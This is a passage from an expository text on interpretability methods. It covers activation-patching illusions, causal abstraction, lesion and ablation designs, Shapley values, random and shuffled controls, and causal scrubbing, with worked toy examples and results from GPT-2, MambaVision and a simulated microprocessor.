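Only neuron $h_3$ carries the number. Neuron $h_1$ is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron $h_2$ is dormant, because it never changes, although changing it would affect the output.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ from input 5 into input 1:

1. The neurons are $(5,0,5)$ on input 5 and $(1,0,1)$ on input 1, so they differ by $(4,0,4)$.
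2. The amount of $v$ in this difference is $4/\sqrt{2}$, and all of it comes from $h_1$.
3. Adding that amount of $v$ raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 2 each, which gives $(3,2,1)$.
4. The output is $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$.

The network outputs 5, as it would if the researcher had patched $h_3$, although $h_3$ is still 1. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the disconnected neuron, $h_1$, and used it to activate the dormant neuron, $h_2$. The amount of $v$ is normal for input 5, and the rest of the activity is normal for input 1. But no input produces $(3,2,1)$, because $h_2$ is 0 for every input.

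Ablation is no more reliable in this example. Removing the direction $v$ on input 1 leaves $(0.5,-0.5,1)$ and reduces the output to 0, as deleting $h_3$ does.

### A direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier ones about Mary and John. The model has to work out whether the right name came first or second. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how far the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference is gone.

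The researchers used DAS to find a direction in the eighth layer's MLP, which earlier work had found did not contribute significantly to this task. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity have no effect on the output. They split the direction into a part that affects the MLP's output and a part that does not.

| Patch | Reduction in preference for the right name | Predictions flipped |
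|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part the weights use | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Part the weights ignore | 0% | 0.0% |

Neither part has much effect alone, but together they remove almost half of the preference. We would expect this if the ignored part distinguishes the two sentences and the other part is mostly dormant. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, so the MLP doesn't seem to pass on the position of the names in normal operation.

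DAS gave better results in the residual stream, at a point where earlier work had shown the position signal passes. The learned direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, and the part that the later weights use reduced it by 127.5%. DAS can therefore find a genuine signal, but an effect on the output alone doesn't show that it has found one.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the test for it can also reject genuine directions. In the toy network, the part of $h_3$ that the output weights use is $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching with this vector from input 5 into input 1 gives only 1.8, whereas patching $h_3$ itself gives 5, so the test classifies $h_3$ as an illusion too.

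This calculation depends on the length of the vector. The vector $(0,0.4,0.2)$ is shorter than 1, and Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length removes the discrepancy in this network, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the discrepancy larger. The patched neurons become $(1,1.6,1.8)$, and the output is $2\times 1.6+1.8=5$. Rescaling has the same effect on the supposedly illusory direction, because the part of it that the weights use points the same way. The test therefore accepts both directions with rescaling. Without it, the test gives 1.8 for $h_3$ and 2.6 for the illusory direction, so it rejects both. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that this test can't separate the two in the toy network.

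They also argue that the effect is a fact about the geometry of the network's activity and not an illusion. Patching three perpendicular directions from input 5 into input 1 makes their point clearer:

| Direction | Change in output |
|---|---|
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | +4 |
| $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | −4 |
| $h_3$ | +4 |
| All three | +4 |

On this description, the network computes $x - x + x$, and one could say that it copies the number in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between descriptions is artificial in the toy network, but reply that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activity with that of other components. This is a good reply if the question is whether the MLP belongs to the mechanism, since asking that already means treating the MLP as a separate component.

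Wu and colleagues also object that the GPT-2 patch flipped at most 4.2% of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They report accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that counting flipped predictions is too strict a measure when several components share a job, because three components that each removed half of the preference would together reliably change the answer. The patch consistently shifted the preference by 46.7%, which is hard to dismiss as nothing, especially since patching the whole MLP moves the preference the other way.

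### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why a learned direction often has a larger effect than the entire activation that contains it. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as they do exactly in the table above. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output in the opposite direction.

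DAS usually looks for directions that make the desired answer as likely as possible, so it tends to select parts of the state that are normally counteracted by other parts, which the patch doesn't copy. In one example, a small language model is given a film review and outputs either "great" or "terrible". Patching a learned direction just before the output moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did. On a benchmark called CausalGym, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state.

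Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the explanation by changing only DAS's training objective. Across 14 models, DAS applied just before the output originally had a far larger effect than replacing the whole input. When they trained it to match the effect of replacing the whole input, its effect fell close to that target. The excess therefore comes largely from the training method. As a check, they recommend patching the whole state at the same place, since this involves no training.

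The check also gives a reason to question Makelov and colleagues' success in the residual stream, where their learned direction scored 140.7% but patching the whole stream scored only 123.6%. The direction may well carry the position signal, but its score probably overstates how much.

Whole-state patching also has a weakness: if a component contains two opposing signals, patching all of it can hide both. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that most MLPs contain pairs of signals that cancel perfectly, but partial cancellation between components is common, as the counterweights in the true-or-false experiments showed.

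### Ordinary parts, unusual combinations

When a researcher combines activations from two inputs, the combination can fall outside the normal range even if each value is within it. Similarly, some adults weigh 45 kilograms and some are two metres tall, but hardly anyone is both. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using two neurons whose joint activity always stays within a circle of radius 1. If one input gives $(1,0)$ and another gives $(0,1)$, taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the circle at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$ from its centre. They also prove that, with enough such patches, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

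They also measured such departures for three common methods, including DAS. With each method, the states after the intervention differed from natural states more than natural states differ from one another.

A departure is harmless if it does not affect later layers. To show how one can be harmful, Grant and colleagues built a small network that outputs "A" when any of three later units is active. On natural inputs of type A, either the first or the second unit is active, and on type B none is. The researchers then used a common kind of patch, which adds the average difference between A states and B states to a B state. For one of the two B inputs, the output changed to "A", but only because the patch activated the third unit, which no natural input activates. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the patch had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising A.

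Grant and colleagues also moved the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, and the answer was no longer A. They take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the effect. But in this network, an equal mixture of the two A states activates no units, even though each state activates some on its own. A mixture of natural states can be a state the network never reaches, so this correction isn't always safe.

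A harmful departure may also go unnoticed if the experiment tests only one context. In an extended version of the network, the patched state gives the expected answer until a separate context signal passes 0.75, when the answer switches to a third option. A natural state never causes that switch while the signal is below 1.

To lessen the problem, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps patched states close to the average of natural states with the same intended meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced departures from natural states without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that even small departures can activate hidden pathways.

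### When the rest of the network matters

Even if a patch activates no hidden pathway, its effect may depend on what the rest of the network is doing. The disagreement between noising and denoising in GPT-2 came from this interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show what determines its size:

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how much the component's output differs between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ is how much the activity that bypasses the component differs, and $\bar{H}$ measures how curved the later layers' response is. If any of these is zero, there is no interaction. When the researchers gradually moved the activations of six attention heads from one input's value to the other's, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

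Choosing two very similar inputs therefore makes patching more reliable, but the test then covers fewer components.

Interaction can also hide important components. The backup name movers had small effects under noising partly because their interaction was negative. Denoising avoids the interaction term, but it undervalues the heads that detect a repeated name, so neither measure ranks components correctly for every purpose.

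Researchers may underestimate the problem if they test their methods on artificial networks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers compiled from programs, which researchers use as benchmarks because their mechanisms are known. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs, so a method could do well on these networks and still mislead in a trained language model.

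### Does a network implement an algorithm?

Patching can also test an explanation of how a whole network works. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully simplifies a complicated network. Roughly, each variable in the algorithm must correspond to something in the network, and matching changes to the two must have matching effects.

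Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. The researcher picks out the activations thought to hold the first sum, then runs the network on 1, 2 and 3 while replacing those activations with the ones from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the proposal is right, the network should output $(4+5)+3=12$. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

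More than one explanation of the same network can pass this test. In the toy network that copies a number, a researcher could say that the copy is stored in $h_3$ or in the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching either one always gives the predicted output, so both explanations score 100%. Wu and colleagues treat this as a case where one network has several correct abstractions.

The explanations can differ about the algorithm as well as its location. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that many algorithms can correspond to the same network. It also proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can correspond perfectly to any algorithm if researchers put no limit on how they translate between the two.

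The main reason is that different inputs usually leave a network in different states. A sufficiently flexible translation can identify the input from the state, calculate what the algorithm would do next, and select a new state that leads to the right output. The translation then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models whose weights were still random. On the task with Mary and John, a flexible translation reached 100% interchange accuracy, even though these models can't do the task. They also got near-perfect results from the smallest trained models they tested, which can't do it either.

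The proof does not apply if translations must be linear, as in DAS. But networks seem to store some information in nonlinear ways, and a linear translation would miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They found that as training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the translation needed may therefore be more informative than the score alone.

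### Do extreme interventions settle the matter?

More extreme values may not separate explanations that pass every test with ordinary values. One series of experiments on a toy network tested two subcircuits, each a subset of the network's nodes and connections. Both behaved like the full network on ordinary inputs, noisy inputs and inputs outside the usual range.

The experimenters then changed the same node in the full network and in each subcircuit, and compared how the outputs changed. With ordinary values, one subcircuit followed the full network slightly more closely than the other. With extreme values, most subcircuits passed, so the test was less informative. This is probably because the nodes' response levels off at extreme values, so very different circuits give the same output.

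The researchers also changed nodes that were in the full network but in neither subcircuit. Setting these nodes to ordinary values had little effect, as both explanations predicted. Extreme values changed the full network's output so much that no subcircuit matched it. This showed that the excluded nodes could influence the output, but it didn't help to choose between the two subcircuits.

A different kind of swap was more useful. The experimenters treated each subcircuit as a single component and exchanged either its activity or the activity of everything outside it between two inputs. Several subcircuits scored perfectly when their own activity was exchanged, but one scored highest when the activity outside it was exchanged. Versions of that subcircuit with the same nodes but different connections still tied. The result rests on only four inputs to a very small network, but it shows that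 a more extreme value isn't necessarily more informative.

Extreme interventions can still answer some questions that ordinary ones can't. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone never changes the output, so both neurons look equally irrelevant. Setting $h_2$ to 1, a value it never takes, raises the output by 2, while setting $h_1$ to any value has no effect. Only the extreme intervention shows that $h_2$ is connected to the output. However, $h_2$ is not on the path from input to output, because the input never changes it.

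Removing components can reveal more about normal operation when some components are redundant, as when researchers silenced both sides of a mouse's motor area or removed GPT-2's name movers to find their backups. In both cases, the researchers chose how to disrupt the system's organisation based on where the competing explanations predicted different results.

Unusual inputs can also distinguish between competing explanations, as they did for the transformers that classified strings of parentheses. This does not require changing the network's activations directly. The network computes its own response to an unusual input, so its internal states still fit together in the usual way, even if researchers have not seen those states before.

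## Which experimental designs make a lesion result more informative?

Engineers know how a computer chip works, so researchers can lesion one and check whether the results lead them to the right explanation. Jonas and Kording did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using a simulation of the chip from an early Atari games console.

### Disabling transistors one at a time

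The chip has 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and started each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as failed if the chip did not draw its first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

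No transistor is specialised for a game, though someone who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Transistors form small circuits that do simple jobs, such as adding two binary digits, and any program can use these circuits. A transistor that only one game needs probably belongs to a circuit that the other two games don't use as they start up. Testing a different set of games would probably give a different list of such transistors.

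Recording from the intact chip was misleading too. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although none was directly involved in setting it. The correlation probably came from differences between stages of the game.

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the experimenter also controlled which instructions the chip was running. If the chip only added pairs of binary digits, disabling one transistor might leave 0 + 1 correct but make 1 + 1 give 0 instead of 10. This error would be evidence that the transistor helps to carry the 1, whereas almost any fault could stop Donkey Kong from starting. The experimenter would also need to suspect that the chip contained adders, and Jonas and Kording think better theories would have been the most obvious help to them.

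Researchers can also check their methods on neural networks with known circuits. *MIB* includes a network trained to complete the sentences about Mary and John using a circuit its designers chose. A method does well if it ranks the connections in that circuit above the others. Networks built around a chosen circuit may be too easy a test, though, because components hardly interacted in most of the compiled transformers that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined.

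### Disabling components together

Joint lesions can reveal redundancy, as silencing both sides of a mouse's motor area did, but researchers must then decide how much of the effect to attribute to each component. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort among the players.

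Imagine starting with every component disabled and restoring them one at a time in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average improvement in performance at the moment of its return, over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the performance when only the components in $S$ are intact, the value for component $i$ among $n$ components is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_R \big[v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\big]$$

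where $R$ is an order and $S_i(R)$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in it.

The table compares a redundant pair of components, P and Q, with a pair that works only when both are intact. Performance is 1 if the output appears and 0 if it doesn't.

| Intact components | Redundant pair | Pair that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| P only | 1 | 0 |
| Q only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

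In the redundant pair, removing P or Q alone makes no difference, but removing both eliminates the output. When both have been removed, restoring either one raises performance from 0 to 1, and restoring the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each component a Shapley value of ½, whereas single lesions would give each a value of 0.

When the mechanism needs both components, each also has a Shapley value of ½, because whichever we restore second adds 1. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish redundancy from joint necessity. We can distinguish them by calculating the interaction, $v(PQ) - v(P) - v(Q) + v(\text{neither})$, which is −1 for redundancy and +1 for joint necessity.

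A dormant backup would also receive a Shapley value of ½, even if it did nothing until the main component failed. Oxygen would receive ½ in the forest fire too, if the match received the other half. The Shapley value corrects for redundancy, but it doesn't show whether a component is active in the intact system or is only a standing condition.

The calculation needs a result for every combination of lesions, and $n$ components have $2^n$ combinations. Zavaglia and colleagues had data from 148 stroke patients and divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations. They had 77 patterns of damage for the left hemisphere and 72 for the right, so they trained a statistical model to predict a score for every combination. They describe an earlier study in which researchers identified four of 11 regions as important for a task of finding the middle of a line, with only 23 patients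 for 2,048 combinations. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* uses 150 areas and one region for the rest of the brain, which gives more than $10^{45}$ combinations.

Results like these depend heavily on the predictions. The model that worked best for Zavaglia and colleagues was linear, and a linear model can barely represent cases where the effect of one lesion depends on another. It might therefore hide the redundancy that the method is meant to uncover. This is less of a problem in artificial networks, where researchers can perform the lesions themselves. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) did this with a small network that plays an arcade game.

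A Shapley value also doesn't show when a component contributes. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* uses the example of an orchestra, where a player's value summarises their contribution to the whole piece but not when they made it. In Morandell and Huber's mice, silencing one motor area had a significant effect while the paw was vibrating but not during the wait that followed. A single value for the whole trial would not have shown this difference.

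### Controlling for damage in general

Removing a large part of a system may disrupt it whatever that part does. One control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tests a network trained on gene activity in individual cells. The researchers ranked its 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched known links between regulatory genes and their targets. Removing the top-ranked heads had no significant effect, but removing 20 random heads lowered the network's score from about 0.704 to 0.697, a small but statistically clear drop. The test could therefore detect harm, and the heads that looked most relevant seemed to matter less than random ones.

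A random control becomes impractical when the set under test is very large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a group of 443 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Pythia-2.8B. The group contained more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so no separate set could match its number of heads in every layer. The closest control shared 222 heads with the group.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares mean ablation with a control disturbance of the same size. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers in which some blocks use attention and others use a different design called Mamba. Mean ablation replaces a block's output $x$ with its average output $\bar{x}$, which is the same as adding $\bar{x}-x$ to the output. For the control, Kousar and Zia added the same numbers in a shuffled order, so the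 disturbance was equally large and entered at the same place but no longer matched what the block had computed.

In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating one attention block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block, but the shuffled disturbance used as a control lowered it by 1.29 points on average. The size of the drop therefore gives little reason to think the block computes anything special, although a standard analysis would call it the most important block. The same test did detect larger effects than the controls produced in another image classifier, DeiT-Small, where some ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls.

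Equal losses can have different causes, however. The control keeps the block's output and adds noise to it, whereas ablation removes the output. In Li and Janson's terms, the control involves spoofing without deletion, so the two losses might be similar only by coincidence.

Shuffling can also be unusually disruptive, because it may put large values where the network normally has small ones. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled disturbance caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the actual ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control that kept each number in its place but randomly reversed some of the signs. For MambaVision, the two controls gave very similar results.

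They also used the control to interpret joint lesions. Removing the six attention blocks in the smallest model one at a time lowered performance by a total of about 3 points, but removing them together lowered it by 20.6 points. Part of the difference could come from disturbing six places at once. Shuffled disturbances to all six, arranged to reinforce each other as the real ones did, lowered performance by 7.8 points. The remaining 12.8 points or so seem to depend on what the blocks compute.

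Shapley values for the six blocks would add up to the full 20.6 points, since restoring the blocks in any order recovers the whole loss. They would average 3.4 points per block, compared with 0.5 when each is removed alone. The blocks together carry a lot of information, which no single lesion revealed.

### Comparing effects on different tasks

If a lesion impairs one task but not another, neuropsychologists call the pattern a single dissociation. It suggests that the tasks depend on partly different functions, but the impaired task might just be harder and therefore more sensitive to any damage. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs the first task but not the second and another does the reverse.

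To conclude that each region has its own function, a researcher also has to assume that the tasks isolate separate functions and that each lesion mostly affects the region it damages. The games chip shows how the first assumption can fail. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the results form a double dissociation, even though both games run on the same general-purpose processor and neither transistor has a function specific to its game.

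The second assumption can fail in the brain. In the Sprague effect, damage to the visual cortex on one side can impair an animal's vision, and a further lesion to the superior colliculus on the other side can partly restore it. After the first lesion alone, a researcher might conclude that the remaining circuits couldn't support the lost vision, but the intact colliculus may have been suppressing them. Zavaglia and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, establishing what each region contributes requires results for every combination of intact and damaged regions.

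Li and Subramani applied a similar idea when they removed language models' circuits for six tasks and compared the effects across tasks. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were barely specific to their task. With circuits made of individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy more than removing another task's circuit. The difference averaged 29.4 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 26.8 with the other.

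The coarser circuits were unspecific largely because they overlapped. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. Li and Subramani also tried removing only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in another's. Removing addition's components this way eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, the removal harmed other tasks about as much as the target task, or more. Addition therefore shows a single dissociation but not a double one, because no other task shows the reverse pattern.

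The neuron circuits were specific to a task but left out most of what the model used on any one example. For a typical example, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered belonged to the task's shared circuit, compared with 78 to 89% of the components in the coarser circuits.

A component can also belong to a mechanism without being specific to it. An adder in the games chip, for example, may belong to the mechanisms for all three games. The specificity test is useful for claims that a component does something distinctive for one task, which are a form of operation claim.

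### Putting something back

An animal may fail a task after a lesion because the procedure caused lasting damage elsewhere. This explanation becomes much less likely if the behaviour returns when the experimenter restores the component. Light-based silencing makes this test possible, and Quintana and colleagues used it to switch the silencing of V1 on and off. Recovery doesn't show what the component does, though, because restoring a standing condition would also bring the behaviour back.

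In a neural network, undoing an ablation always restores the output exactly, so the result is uninformative. Denoising, which restores a component's normal activation in a corrupted run, is more useful. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares denoising with setting the same components to zero in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The two measurements never matched, as one would expect, because the interventions test different things.

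A more demanding test is to replace the disabled component with a substitute that performs only the operation the researcher has proposed. If the substitute restores the behaviour, the proposed operation is enough for that role, at least on the inputs tested. Jonas and Kording describe a similar standard for the brain, where scientists would understand a region when they could replace it with an artificial component.

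Kousar and Zia tested a version of this on the Mamba blocks in MambaVision, which pass information between parts of an image and adjust their settings to each image. Replacing all six blocks' outputs with averages lowered accuracy by 3.90 percentage points. Keeping the blocks but fixing their settings to the same values for every image lowered it by only 0.79 points. The simplified blocks therefore preserved about 80% of the original contribution to accuracy, which suggests that most of that contribution doesn't depend on adjusting to the image.

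The small loss might have meant that the method was bad at detecting this adjustment. To check, Kousar and Zia gave a small language model built from Mamba blocks random sequences that repeated once. The model could predict the second copy only by using the first, so it needed settings that responded to the input. It normally predicted 19% of the second copy correctly, but this fell to zero when they fixed one of the three kinds of setting. The result for images is more convincing because the method detected the effect in this positive control, a test where researchers know an effect should appear.

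### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, a method that tests a hypothesis about an entire neural network by replacing many activations at once. The researcher starts with a claim about which differences between inputs a component ignores, then replaces the component's activation with its activation on another input that should be equivalent if the claim is true.

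For example, suppose someone claims that an attention head encodes only whether the right name came first or second. Replacing its activation on a sentence about Mary and John with its activation on a sentence about two other people should then leave the network's performance unchanged, provided the right name is in the same position in both. If performance drops, the head must also carry other information that the network uses.

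Causal scrubbing tests whether the researcher's description of a component has left anything out, which ablation does not. But a hypothesis can pass too easily if it treats every detail of the input as important, because then no two inputs are equivalent and there is nothing to swap. Kousar and Zia note that causal scrubbing helped make resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation.

### Coordinating several methods

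Each design addresses only some of the problems with lesions. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should therefore combine methods in a planned sequence, as biologists do, and use each result to decide what to test next. They illustrate this with work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers thought that some of its neurons detected curves, and they investigated in several steps:

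1. They generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible and grouped neurons that preferred similar features.
2. They checked that the supposed curve detectors also responded to curves in natural photographs.
3. They tested whether these neurons merely recognised particular curved objects. The neurons still responded to artificial curves when the researchers changed the colour or fill.
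4. They traced the connections back through five layers and found that earlier neurons detected simpler features such as lines, which later ones combined into curves.
5. They set the weights of a new network by hand to follow this design, and its neurons responded much like the originals.

Kästner and Crook consider the last step a severe test, meaning that a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, so a simple description that reproduces its responses is impressive. The rebuilt circuit shows how the neurons could detect curves, but not whether the rest of InceptionV1 uses them to classify images. Removing the curve detectors or changing their activity would help answer that.

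Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also argue for a coordinated strategy and for studying behaviour more closely before intervening. Unusual inputs and patterns of error can suggest which algorithm a network is using and therefore which components to test. They also argue that a network need not have one correct division into components, because mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms and the best level depends on the question. To explain arithmetic on the games chip, for instance, it would be better to study adders than single transistors. A coordinated strategy can therefore also include work to identify the component and its activity, which matched interlevel experiments take as given.

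Joint lesions, Shapley values, double dissociations and ablation-based specificity tests are still lesion-style designs. Comparison with random removal is too, because the control also damages the system. Kousar and Zia's shuffled disturbance doesn't remove the block's output, but it pushes the network into states it wouldn't normally reach, so it isn't a test under normal operation either.

Forcing a transistor to stay on is harder to classify. A transistor can be on at any moment in normal operation, but it doesn't normally stay on for a whole game, so holding it on that long works like a lesion.

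Causal scrubbing, denoising and suitably limited graded doses keep a component's activity within its usual range, although they can still create unnatural combinations of activity. Recording tests showed how the curve detectors respond to photographs. An experimenter who controlled which instructions a microprocessor runs and recorded from its transistors, without disabling any, would also be testing it under normal operation.
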